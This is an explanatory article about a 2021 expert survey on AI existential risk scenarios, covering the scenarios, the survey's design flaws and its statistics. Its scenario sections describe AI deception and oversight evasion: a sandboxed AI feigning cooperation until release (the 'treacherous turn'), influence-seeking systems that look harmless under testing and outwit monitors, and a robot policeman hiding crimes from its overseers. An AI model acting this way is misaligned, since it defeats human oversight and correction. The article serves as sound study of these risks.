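# The 2021 survey of AI existential risk scenarios

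## The question and the five scenarios

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett ran an online survey on which AI-caused existential catastrophes specialists think most likely. They published a summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, on 8 June 2021. The respondents worked in AI safety, the technical study of how to make AI systems behave as intended, or in AI governance, which deals with the institutions that build and use them. They were asked to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that each of five scenarios, or something else, was the cause. No scenario stood out clearly as the most likely, respondents' estimates differed widely, and the typical respondent had little confidence in their own answers.

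An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Humanity would arguably have suffered one even if it lived on for millions of years under an unbreakable tyranny. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* counts a catastrophe as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, according to the definition a reader quotes in the comments on the paper's LessWrong copy. This includes an AI that kills everyone, a war that could not have become a catastrophe without AI, and a humanity that survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. In the same discussion, the authors confirmed that they meant to include even a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented if someone had built it in time.

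A risk scenario, or threat model, is an account of how AI leads to such a catastrophe. Three of the survey's five scenarios involve misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. These three end in AI takeover, in which misaligned systems make the most consequential decisions about the future. In the other two, war and misuse, people do the damage and AI makes it possible.

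Respondents were told to assume that the catastrophe had happened, so their answers don't show how likely it is. For example, a 20% share for war implies a 2% chance of an AI-driven existential war if the respondent put the overall risk at 10%, but a 10% chance if they put it at 50%.

### Why the question arose

For a long time, people who worried about AI mostly had one scenario in mind. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace part of it to I. J. Good, who argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, described a similar "default scenario", in which the first AI able to modify itself and surpass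 humans potentially gains almost absolute physical power over the world. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that such power would be dangerous because a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and very different goals would lead a system to the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and preventing people from interfering. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) collected these ideas and brought them to a wide public.

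By 2020 some researchers in the field were criticising this picture. One was Ben Garfinkel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who gave his objections in an interview published a month before the survey as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Garfinkel doubted that a single system would leap ahead of everything else. If abilities and generality grow year by year, the first system that can do everything a person can do will arrive in a world that already has many very capable systems, and people will probably have seen smaller versions of its faults. He also thought that the classic arguments relied on vague concepts, such as "optimisation power", and on toy examples. Those examples often depend on the difficulty of stating human preferences precisely, yet engineers already train systems to recognise faces and fly helicopters, tasks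 that nobody can specify precisely either.

Garfinkel did not dismiss the worry, and he supported the growth of AI safety research, but he criticized the state of the literature. He disagreed with much of the work that had been developed in detail. He found the newer arguments more plausible, but in many cases they amounted to "a couple of blog posts", and he would not have wanted millions of dollars and many careers to rest on those posts alone.

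Clarke and colleagues started from the same observation, that critics had weakened the original scenario and several alternatives had appeared, few of them with the detail of a book or the rigour of a peer-reviewed paper. It was no longer clear which scenario the experts believed, and they gave two reasons for finding out. First, there were many scenarios and each would take a lot of time to analyse properly, so it would help to know which ones leading researchers found plausible before choosing which to work on. Second, they expected leading researchers' views to shape those of everyone else in the field, and wanted to make the full range of opinion public so that people could at least see where they disagreed. One problem with the first reason is that if nobody has worked a scenario out in detail, an expert's probability for it rests on the same limited analysis. Clarke and colleagues presented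 the survey as only a first step.

The survey covered the five scenarios that had been most prominent in earlier discussion. Except for the oldest, almost all had become prominent only in the previous four years or so.

### Three routes to AI takeover

The survey labels the oldest scenario "Superintelligence". A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world, and the future then contains very little of what people value. The system doesn't have to be malicious. In Bostrom's best-known example, which Burden and colleagues retell, a system tasked with making as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory, and blocks its overseers because their interference would mean fewer paperclips.

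Bostrom describes how people might release such a system in a passage of the book that also appears separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. Over some decades, cars and military robots become more automated. There are accidents, but better systems have fewer of them, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. A research group then builds a "seed AI", a general system that can improve itself, and tests it in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the outside world. The system cooperates, more convincingly as it becomes more intelligent, and the researchers let it out. They mistakenly treat the test as evidence about the system's goals, when a weak system may have good reason to cooperate whatever its goals are. Once the system is strong enough, it acts on its goals directly, a change that Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

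Suppose an AI's goal is to "make the project's sponsor happy". While the AI can do little, the way to achieve this is to give helpful answers and earn money, which is roughly what the sponsor had in mind. A more intelligent version works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve it more fully and reliably. Nobody can stop the AI if it has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination, and until then it can hide the plan. Bostrom warns against attributing the treacherous turn only to self-preservation, since an AI might even accept being shut down, and malfunction in some reassuring way, if that made engineers trust a successor with similar goals.

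The chain depends heavily on a fast rise, because a slow one would give people time to notice faults and rivals time to catch up. Scott Alexander's blog post on the survey, *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, offers two reasons the rise might be fast. AIs slightly above human level could speed up AI research, or a vastly superhuman system might need only a few times the computing power of a human-level one.

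The authors later thought the label "probably a mistake". Bostrom's book contains many scenarios, including a chapter on "multipolar" ones, in which no single power dominates, and this is just the one they think most people remember. A respondent who took the label to cover the whole book would have answered a broader question than the one in the description.

The next two scenarios come from *What failure looks like*, an essay that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published in March 2019. Christiano describes a world that has handed much of its work to AI over a period of years. He thinks failure will probably not look like a powerful, malicious AI taking its creators by surprise. The survey treats the essay's two parts as separate scenarios and lists part 2 first, but part 2 builds on part 1 and is easier to follow after it.

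Part 1 starts from a limit of machine learning, which trains a system on data and feedback instead of giving it written rules. Trial and error works well on goals that someone can measure quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice. It is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Because machine learning makes measurable goals far easier to pursue, companies, police forces and legislatures give their AI systems proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people care about. Under enough pressure, improving the proxies no longer serves the real aims. A police force whose systems must reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security eventually does so by suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures. In Alexander's version, a robot policeman ordered to lower the crime rate makes crimes as hard as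 possible to report, then deceives everyone who might close the loophole.

People can repair this for a while by choosing better proxies and banning the worst abuses. Christiano thinks the repairs will stop working because the system becomes too complicated for human reasoning, so the repair work goes to machines trained by trial and error, which have measurable targets of their own. Countries that try to slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile, people really are getting richer, educated people sincerely disagree about whether anything is wrong, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that humans have lost control. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". Humans may well survive it. The survey mentions only permanently losing "some influence over the future", and two careful respondents could disagree about how much influence must be lost before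 the loss counts as existential.

Part 2 is the influence-seeking scenario, and some later discussions, such as Alexander's list, call it by that name. The problem begins in training, which tries out enormous numbers of candidate behaviours and keeps those that score well. Once the candidates include systems that understand the world, a system that seeks influence for its own purposes will also score well, because doing what the trainers reward is a good way to be given more to do. The trainers cannot use the score to tell it apart from a system that has the intended goal.

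The argument depends mainly on how often this would happen, which Christiano says he does not know. He worries because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. Garfinkel, discussing the classic arguments, urges care with this kind of counting. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but nobody predicts open windows, because the process that produces aeroplanes does not pick designs at random. Christiano similarly allows that, because training modifies successful systems a little at a time, it might arrive at systems that do roughly the right thing before any of them is sophisticated enough to seek influence effectively. But he adds that at a later stage a slightly stronger tendency to seek influence could improve the score as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal, and he still finds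 it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

If it does appear, testing may make matters worse. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem harmless makes seeming harmless the best strategy. When the systems can outthink their human monitors, the monitoring has to be automatic, and the monitors are trained in the same kind of way. At first the consequences are small, such as an automated company that disappears with the money. If people deal with the small failures well, they may never get a medium-sized one that would prompt a serious response. Then a shock hits, perhaps a war or a large cyberattack, at a time when society could not recover from many automated systems failing at once. Some fail, which makes the disturbance larger, and for the rest, securing influence in the aftermath becomes a better strategy than continuing to behave as intended. Christiano also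 imagines a quieter version in which military leaders issue an order and find it ignored. Either version differs from an ordinary disaster because the systems are still there afterwards and are too sophisticated to remove.

Unlike in the "Superintelligence" scenario, the danger in part 2 comes from many systems already at work throughout the economy, with no single one far ahead of the rest. Christiano attributes this difference partly to the pace of progress. If progress were fast enough, he would expect something closer to the stereotypical "Superintelligence" scenario, with the same underlying problems occurring inside one laboratory.

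### War and misuse

For war, the survey cites Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda from the Future of Humanity Institute that lists great-power war, possibly nuclear, as one of four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Dafoe describes two ways AI could lead to war. First, it could give one side a large advantage in striking first, or shift the balance of power so fast that a great power sees a reason to fight now rather than later. Second, a crisis could become too complex to understand and escalate into a war nobody wanted, faster than people can manage. He also says AI might change how secure nuclear retaliation is. Deterrence depends on each side being able to hit back after an attack, so a state that believed its rival's AI was about to take that ability away might strike before that happened.

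In the war scenario, the AI systems may work exactly as their owners intended. The survey's definition covers only catastrophes that would not have happened without developments in AI and whose immediate cause is deliberate human action, such as the use of nuclear or AI-enabled weapons. Dafoe's paragraph on the subject describes how a war would start but not why humanity could not recover from it, so respondents must assume a war destructive enough to end humanity or cripple it permanently.

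The misuse scenario draws on *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 post by Holden Karnofsky explaining why the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, was about to make AI risk a priority. Karnofsky argued that AI could speed up the development of some other enormously powerful technology, which could then reach terrorists, authoritarian rulers or others seeking power. He thought the possible damage was "nearly limitless" and perhaps permanent. He distinguished misuse from accidents, in which a system does harm that nobody intended, and said that misuse should not dominate thinking about AI any more than it does for other powerful technologies.

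Alexander gives two examples of misuse. Terrorists might use a biological weapon designed by an AI, and extinction would make the result permanent. A dictatorship might use AI to predict, watch and crush dissent so well that it never falls. Dafoe describes how this second case could work under a separate heading, "robust totalitarianism", in which lie detection, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere shift power from the public to its leaders. People would then have lost the usual means of removing a bad government. To separate misuse from war, the survey excluded any misuse in a war that would not have occurred without AI, though the five descriptions still overlap in places.

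Dafoe's agenda also describes a danger that does not fit neatly into any of the five scenarios. Even if the world avoided tyranny, war and misaligned AI, competition could repeatedly force everyone to give up some of what they value to keep up, until little of it was left. The survey had a sixth option, "other scenarios", for anything the five descriptions did not cover.

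## How the survey was run and where its design was weak

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett tested their questions in about ten "walkthroughs" before sending out the survey. In each one, a tester filled in the survey during a call and thought aloud, mentioning anything that seemed confusing or wrong. The researchers revised the questions as they went and stopped when testers were more or less happy with them. Clarke later judged that the walkthroughs produced much richer feedback than emailed notes would have, with less work for the testers. The method has a drawback in a small field, because the most helpful testers were people the researchers would also have wanted as respondents.

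The authors consulted Spencer Greenberg about survey design. On his advice, they put one question on each page and had people choose a probability from a list instead of using a slider or typing in a number. Sliders take about twice as long to use, and people tend to move them away from the middle, which can split the answers artificially into two groups. Typing in a number is a problem because most people reason poorly about very small probabilities.

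### Who answered

The survey went to 135 researchers, and 75 replied, a response rate of 56%. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* lists twelve organisations where the invited researchers worked. Five deal mainly with AI: AI Impacts, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Montreal institute Mila, the Partnership on AI, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk have a wider remit. The other two are the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies policy, and Open Philanthropy. Some independent researchers also received the survey.

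The published list, which is not exhaustive, includes neither OpenAI nor DeepMind, two leading AI companies. Rob Bensinger's *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021) reports a similar survey that 44 people answered in May 2021. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, had approached both companies, and he told one of the 2020 survey's authors that the earlier survey had left them out. He thought that the 2020 sample therefore had fewer AI researchers and more people from small groups, or from groups with other priorities. He still found the selection "super reasonable". The 2020 survey's researchers had looked for people who had taken the time to form their own views about existential risk from AI.

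The mix of organisations can affect estimates of risk a good deal. In Bensinger's survey, the median MIRI respondent saw a 70% chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. Among respondents from other organisations, the median was 26%. Five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were from MIRI, compared with one of the 43 who gave their workplace in the 2020 survey. Respondents' backgrounds also seem to have affected how they ranked the scenarios. In *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Alexander noticed that people in policy were slightly more worried about war and misuse, and technical people about optimisation going wrong. Reading from graphs, he put the gap at something like 15% against 10%. An average over all 75 people therefore depends partly on how many from each group replied.

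The respondents had all chosen to work on AI risk or a related area, so their answers cannot represent AI experts in general. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) accordingly lists the survey as one of two that covered safety and governance experts, separately from six surveys of AI experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a "massive divergence" among AI experts, some of whom doubt the threat models or think the risks unfounded. These skeptics could still say which scenario would be the most likely cause if a catastrophe happened, but there is little reason to expect them to give the same answer as people who have built careers on the problem.

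The survey was meant to inform the field itself, so a narrow population suited its purpose. The results are incomplete even for that population, since sixty of the invited researchers did not reply and the published summary does not compare them with those who did.

The authors promised that only the three of them would see the raw answers. Anonymity did not remove all social pressure. In the discussion of Bensinger's results, one respondent recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% to things that reputable colleagues would probably put at 10%, for fear of making the community look "a bit weird". This respondent gave the true figures anyway, but others in that position may have lowered theirs. The same respondent remembered the survey as well designed.

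### What the central question measured

Respondents answered the central question with conditional probabilities, giving each scenario's share of the risk on the assumption that a catastrophe had occurred. A scenario's share can therefore change even if its own probability doesn't. Suppose a researcher sees a 10% chance of catastrophe, made up of 5 percentage points for AI takeover, 2 for AI-driven war and 3 for everything else. War's share is 20%. If new work on alignment then persuades her to cut takeover from 5 points to 1, the total falls to 6% and war's share rises to 33%, though she thinks war is exactly as likely as before.

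Respondents estimated the overall probability in separate questions, with options from 0.0001% to 100%. Bensinger objected that fourteen options were below 10% and only two were above 90%, which he thought made low answers seem normal. The low options also came first, though he doubted that the order made much difference. Greenberg's advice, however, supports including many low options, since anyone who thought the risk was tiny would have found a list with few small values hard to use.

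Respondents could also skip scenarios, because the authors asked them not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. This keeps out some guesses, but the figures for two scenarios may come from partly different groups of people, and those who have spent time on a scenario may have done so because they already found it convincing. Clarke later gave a similar warning about screening questions that set too high a bar, although an hour is a low bar for a specialist. In the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke also said that the rule might have weakened the correlations between people's estimates for different scenarios.

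Finally, respondents rated how certain they were of their answers on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 ("completely certain, like probability estimates for a fair dice"). A 6 therefore meant being certain of the probabilities, as someone can be certain that a fair die has a one in six chance of landing on four. Clarke thought this simple scale worked well. But one rating covered several answers, so a respondent who was confident about war and very unsure about everything else could not express that.

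### Which catastrophes counted

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* defined an AI-caused catastrophe broadly enough to include even a nuclear war that a well-designed AI would have prevented. In the LessWrong comments, one reader called it "a really bad conflation" to combine the risk of too much AI with the risk of too little. Clarke thought combining them was reasonable, because different decisions about AI would have saved humanity in both cases, but agreed that the instructions should have made this clear.

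The reader replied that the decisions were very different, since an expert's estimate of how likely humanity is to get AI right could be a reason to shut down AI research or to fund more of it. Clarke accepted the point but said that the survey was meant only to find out what respondents thought had gone wrong, if something did, and that another survey could cover remedies.

This is a fair defence of the survey's scope, but it does not help if respondents misunderstood it. Daniel Filan, a respondent, remembered being unsure whether to include such catastrophes. Schuett called the criticism justified. Schuett's best guess was that most participants had not thought of these cases, which "probably didn't distort the results in meaningful ways", but Schuett admitted that Filan's comment counted against this.

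Any distortion would inflate the share given to "other scenarios", the result most exposed to this fault. The survey's war scenario requires that developments in AI made the catastrophe possible, which excludes a war that happens because AI was lacking. Such a war does not fit the other four named scenarios either, so a respondent who read the definition broadly would have to put it under "other scenarios". If that respondent thought that half of all the catastrophes covered by the definition happened for lack of AI, they could give the five named scenarios at most 50% in total. A respondent with the same beliefs about AI who read the definition narrowly could give those five scenarios 100%.

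### Overlapping scenarios and vague terms

Several respondents pointed out that the scenarios were not mutually exclusive, and Clarke agreed. Some of the descriptions did rule out overlap. Part 1 of *What failure looks like*, for instance, excluded any case in which part 2 or the "Superintelligence" scenario also occurred. But no exclusion separated part 2 from war, even though Christiano names war as one of the shocks that could set off the failure in part 2. A respondent who imagined a war setting off that failure could have counted it under either scenario.

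The walkthroughs had not settled whether to make the scenarios mutually exclusive. One tester would ask for a change, the authors would make it, and the next tester would ask for the old version back. Clarke concluded that testers are good at finding faults but bad at suggesting fixes. Each option had a drawback. If scenarios overlap, their probabilities do not properly add up, but strict boundaries need rules about mixed cases that respondents must remember and apply.

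In March 2023, when a reader tried to draw conclusions about priorities from the results, Clarke still gave overlap between the scenarios as a reason for caution. The reader replied that the three takeover scenarios did not seem to overlap much with the two in which people do the damage. If so, the combined figure for AI takeover is more reliable than the figure for any one of the three, because confusing one takeover scenario with another does not change the total.

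Vague terms were a harder problem, because they can lead people to answer different questions without anyone noticing. For example, the authors defined "existential catastrophe" partly by a drastic loss of humanity's potential, without saying how large the loss must be. In the discussion of Bensinger's survey, which used similar language, Bensinger said he would count a 10% loss. Another participant quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who required that most of the potential be gone and very little remain. If humans kept half of their potential, Bensinger would count that as an existential catastrophe but Ord would not. The ambiguity matters most for part 1 of *What failure looks like*, where humans may lose only some of their influence.

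Clarke doubted that tighter wording would have solved this, because the field had no set of categories that nearly everyone would accept. The authors had met the same problem in another part of the survey, where they planned to report which arguments motivated researchers to work on AI risk and sorted the arguments into "general" and "specific" ones. Respondents' objections showed that some rejected the distinction and others misunderstood it, so the authors could draw no clear conclusion.

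### Lessons the authors drew

The authors published a copy of the questionnaire and a separate document on the survey's limitations. They said they would do many things differently next time but thought their main findings held up. In October 2021, four months after the summary appeared, Clarke wrote an account of what went wrong.

Nobody on the team had experience with surveys, which Clarke thought had plausibly caused "more mistakes and hassle than it was worth". The team also didn't preregister the study by writing down their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the answers can easily choose one that favours their conclusion without intending to. Clarke admitted mostly hoping that something interesting would emerge from the results. The team went through two laborious rounds of studying the results and writing up conclusions,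 and readers found the first set of conclusions flawed. *Solving the Right Problem*, a later review of the literature on threat models by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, does have a preregistered protocol.

The lack of preregistration does little harm to the medians and ranges, which simply describe what 75 people answered. It matters more for anything the authors inferred from them. Outsiders cannot easily test those inferences either, because the three authors promised that only they would see the raw data. Clarke later found the promise frustrating when the team wanted help with the analysis. Bensinger, by contrast, published an anonymised spreadsheet of his respondents' answers.

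Clarke mainly recommended asking more open questions, such as what the major causes of an AI catastrophe would have been and why. The team had preferred to ask for probabilities because numbers are easier to summarise, but several readers found the answers to the survey's two open questions the most interesting part. Interviews might have been better still, because an interviewer can check that both sides understand a question in the same way, correct a bad question after a few conversations, and ask for the reasoning behind a number. With so few specialists in the field, interviewing many of them might even have taken less time than perfecting a questionnaire. Clarke also suggested something like the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own.

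A member of the survey team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, agreed with most of this in the comments but warned against being too enthusiastic about open questions. People who answer in their own words may each use different concepts, which is the problem Clarke hoped to escape, and whoever sorts the answers into categories has to make many subjective choices. Open questions also tire and annoy people, so some skip questions or give up, and they may differ from those who carry on. The commenter preferred two separate studies, for example interviews to develop hypotheses and then a survey to test them.

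The specialist saw a plausible case for preregistering even exploratory research, where researchers often skip it, but warned that some then stick to an unsuitable plan and report meaningless analyses. The specialist would not generally recommend Greenberg's rules about single-question pages and lists. For screening, the specialist suggested collecting everyone's answers and excluding the less qualified respondents during the analysis. For the one-hour rule, this would have meant asking people how long they had thought about each scenario and collecting their estimates whatever the answer. The authors could then have checked whether the people who had thought longest about a scenario also found it most likely.

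## What the answers showed

The respondents reached no consensus on which scenario was most likely. This can mean that the group's average estimates were close together, that the respondents disagreed with one another, or that each of them was unsure of their own estimates. None of these implies the others. For example, if all 75 people had confidently given each of the six options a one-in-six chance, the averages would have been identical even though nobody disagreed or was unsure.

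### The averages

For most of the named scenarios, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* gives only the range in which the median (the middle answer) and the mean (the average) fall. The more exact means in the table come from a draft of a longer paper by the same three authors, *Existential Risks from AI: A Survey of Expert Opinion*. All the figures are conditional on an AI-caused catastrophe having occurred.

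| Option | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | 10–12.5% | 16% |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | 10–12.5% | 16% |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | 10–12.5% | 18% |
| War | 10–12.5% | 15–18% |
| Misuse | 10–12.5% | 15–18% |
| Other scenarios | 20% | 25% |
| The three takeover scenarios together | 50% | 49% |
| War and misuse together | not published | 26% |

For each of the six options, the mean is higher than the median because some people gave that option a much higher probability than the rest did. One answer of 70% raises the mean of 75 answers by less than a percentage point, so a gap of several points between the mean and the median must come from more than one or two people.

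The medians of the five named scenarios may look more alike than the respondents' opinions were. On the question about overall risk, the answer options jumped from 10% to 15%. If the central question used the same options, a researcher who believed 12% had to choose 10% or 15%. A median in that range could then only be 10%, 15%, or, if the two middle answers were 10% and 15%, 12.5%. The means are also close together, and rounding affects them less because answers rounded up partly cancel out answers rounded down.

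The means for the five named scenarios differ by at most three points, which is too little to rank them. Answers for "Superintelligence" differed from their mean by 13 points on average. With about 75 answers, that implies a standard error of at least 1.5 points, which is roughly how much the mean would typically change with a different group of similar researchers. Chance alone could easily put part 1 of *What failure looks like* two points ahead of "Superintelligence". Schuett told readers of the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* to treat the results only as "signposts" to the scenarios people find most plausible.

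"Other scenarios" ranked highest, but the category can include any number of catastrophes, so its median of 20% does not mean that respondents thought any single unlisted scenario was more likely than war or misuse. Some respondents described their scenarios, most of which had no public write-up. The rest had been covered in less detail than the five on the list. Clarke later noted that at least a few were explicitly variations on the three takeover scenarios, so part of the 25% mean belongs with AI takeover. Even so, the typical respondent thought there was about a one-in-five chance that the actual cause was not among the field's best-known scenarios.

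### How far the respondents differed

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett measured disagreement mainly with the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the answers from their mean. It was 13 percentage points for "Superintelligence" and between 9 and 18 points across the six options.

To show how large that is, the authors imagined the respondents split into six equal camps, each completely certain of a different option. For any one option, a sixth of the people would then answer 100% and everyone else 0%, which gives a mean of 16.7%. The believers would be 83.3 points from the mean and the others 16.7 points, so the mean absolute deviation would be

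1/6 × 83.3 + 5/6 × 16.7 ≈ 27.8 points.

The 13 points for "Superintelligence" are a little under half of that. If each person instead divided their probability evenly between two of the six options, and the options were equally popular, the deviation would be 22.2 points. With three options each it would be 16.7 points, and with four, 11.1. The respondents therefore differed on "Superintelligence" about as much as people who each take three or four of the six options seriously and dismiss the rest, but choose different ones.

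The benchmark of 28 points only suits an option whose mean is close to one sixth. "Other scenarios" had a mean of 25%, and the largest possible deviation with that mean is 37.5 points, which would occur if a quarter of the group answered 100% and the rest answered 0%. The authors did not say which option had the deviation of 18 points. If it was "other scenarios", the disagreement there was also about half of the maximum, rather than the two thirds suggested by a comparison with 28.

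The second measure is the interquartile range, the width of the band that holds the middle half of the answers. For "Superintelligence" the band ran from 5% to 20%, so a quarter of the respondents who gave an estimate put the chance that this scenario was the cause at 5% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. This width of 15 points was at the low end for the six options, whose ranges went up to 31 points.

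The interquartile range can be zero even when a group is sharply divided. In the example of the six camps, five sixths of the people answer 0% for any given option, so both ends of the middle band are at 0%. The range is still useful here because a few extreme answers cannot inflate it. They might account for a large mean absolute deviation, but a band from 5% to 20% means that ordinary respondents differed too.

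Each scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, but five or six such respondents out of 75 would be enough to produce this result.

The authors also reported that 96% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or less to at least one scenario. This is weak evidence of strong opinions, because someone with a nearly even split of 10%, 15%, 15%, 20%, 20% and 20% would be included. If the answer list had nothing between 10% and 15%, low answers were hard to avoid. Six answers of 15% already add up to 90%, so a respondent whose answers came to 100% could avoid going below 15% only by choosing 15% at least four times.

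The next figure, the 89% who gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios, is not much more informative, since a respondent could qualify by giving 10% to two scenarios and 20% to each of the other four. The 64% who gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios is a more informative figure. Those three scenarios can total at most 30%, which leaves at least 70% for the other three if the answers add up to 100%. Using a stricter limit, 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario, and 51% gave 5% or less to at least two.

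All of these percentages measure how unevenly each respondent spread their own probabilities, not how much respondents disagreed with each other. If all 75 had dismissed the same three scenarios, the 64% figure would have been 100%, even though they agreed. But no scenario had a much lower median than the others, so different people must have dismissed different scenarios. Some may also have understood the scenarios differently, since the descriptions were vague and overlapping, and the statistics can't separate that from a real difference of opinion.

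### How sure they were

The median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Only the two ends of the scale had labels, so a 2 means only that the respondent felt nearer to random guessing than to certainty. A respondent could give war a probability of 70% and still rate that estimate as little more than a guess.

Respondents' low confidence makes their disagreement harder to interpret. If two researchers answer 5% and 20% but both rate their confidence at 2, they may not really disagree, since either might have given the other's answer on a different day. In the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, someone who had taken the 2020 survey thought it natural for probability estimates to vary between attempts. Asking some respondents the same questions again a few weeks later would have shown how much of the spread came from this variation, but the published results include only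 one set of answers.

Another commenter there was surprised by how widely the answers to Bensinger's own survey varied and suggested asking everyone for two estimates. The first would be their "inside view", based on their own reasoning, and the second would also take into account what other people think. The commenter expected the second set to be closer together. If so, researchers who know that equally informed colleagues disagree with them might act on probabilities that are more similar than the ones they reach by their own reasoning.

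### AI takeover

The median respondent gave the three takeover scenarios a total probability of 50%, although the medians for the individual scenarios add up to 37.5% at most. The sum of the medians can differ from the median of the sums, which is not true of means. Suppose one researcher gives the three scenarios 40%, 5% and 5%, a second gives them 5%, 40% and 5%, and a third gives them 5%, 5% and 40%. The median for each scenario is 5%, but all three researchers give AI takeover 50% and disagree only about how it would happen.

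Respondents may have agreed more about the likelihood of takeover than about the likelihood of each route to it, but the authors did not publish how widely the totals varied. The authors concluded that misaligned AI taking control was still a common concern but far from the only one.

Another weakness of the 50% figure is that it may depend partly on how the survey divided up the scenarios. Three of the six options were takeover scenarios, so a respondent with no opinion who split the probability evenly would also have given takeover 50%. Clearly not all respondents did this, but many were unsure, and unsure people may stay close to an even split. If they did, listing one kind of takeover and three kinds of war, instead of the reverse, might have produced a lower figure for takeover from the same people.

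The authors also reported that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in AI safety or governance. They warned against assuming from this that Garfinkel and other critics had persuaded many people. Respondents might have found a sudden rise in AI capabilities just as plausible as before, but come to think that another catastrophe would probably happen first.

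New scenarios can also reduce an old scenario's share of the risk. Someone who gave "Superintelligence" 60% of the risk when it was almost the only detailed scenario might lower that to 30% after reading Christiano and Dafoe, only because the total risk now looks twice as large. The 69% also relies on people's memories of what they used to believe. The authors did not publish how far the estimates had fallen, or comparable figures for the other scenarios.

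Bensinger asked in the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* whether people who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another. Clarke posted the correlation coefficients, which run from −1 (one answer always falls as the other rises) to 1 (they always rise together). Clarke saw only weak correlations between some scenarios, perhaps partly because of the one-hour rule.

Answers for the three takeover scenarios were evidently not strongly correlated with one another, as they should have been if the field had consisted of one school worried about misaligned AI and another worried about what people do with it. But weak correlations don't rule out sharply divided camps that each support a single scenario. Because each person's answers share a fixed total, giving more to one option leaves less for the rest, which alone pushes the correlations below zero. In the authors' example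 of six imaginary camps, each certain of a different option, the correlation between any two options would be only −0.2, even though every member would disagree with five sixths of the group.

### The unpublished paper

The full paper gives war and misuse a combined mean of 26%, which is hard to reconcile with the published summary, where each of the five named scenarios has a mean of at least 15%. Two such means add up to at least 30%, and rounding could account for only about one point of the difference.

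Skipped answers are a possible explanation. The mean of the combined answers equals the sum of the separate means if everyone answers every question, but it need not if people skip scenarios. Suppose war and misuse each had a mean of 15% among those who gave an estimate, but one respondent in eight skipped each of them. If the authors counted a skipped answer as zero when they combined the two, the combined mean would be seven eighths of 30%, or about 26%. They may also have worked out the 26% as a remainder, since subtracting 49% for takeover and 25% for "other scenarios" from 100% leaves exactly 26%.

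Both explanations are inferences, because the number of people who skipped each scenario is not public. A median of 12.5% suggests that at least one of the 75 respondents did. If 12.5% was not an answer option, the median must be the midpoint between the two middle answers, which requires an even number of answers.

One of the 2020 survey's authors gave the results on overall risk in the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*. The median was 10% and the mean 23%. For the next 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean 12%. The author thought some respondents might have mistaken "existential catastrophe" for extinction despite the definition, which would have made their answers too low.

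Alexander, discussing the full paper in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, reported that individual estimates of the overall risk ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Respondents therefore disagreed far more than the similar averages for the scenarios suggest.

Alexander also gave a figure of about 25% for the risk without a directed effort to prevent it. The question was about a world in which AI safety and governance received no more money or work from people aligned with effective altruism, longtermism or rationality, three overlapping movements that provided much of the field's support. Respondents therefore seem to have thought that such work would cut the risk by more than half. Many of them did this work themselves, so they were partly judging the value of their own careers.

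Combining the two sets of answers to get a 5% chance of AI takeover (half of 10%) is unreliable if people who expect a catastrophe also tend to expect a particular kind. Suppose one researcher puts the overall risk at 40% and gives takeover 90% of it, while another puts the risk at 2% and gives takeover 10%. Their average risk is 21% and their average share for takeover is 50%, which multiply to 10.5%. But their actual probabilities of takeover are 36% and 0.2%, which average 18.1%. Only the raw answers would show whether something similar happened in the survey.

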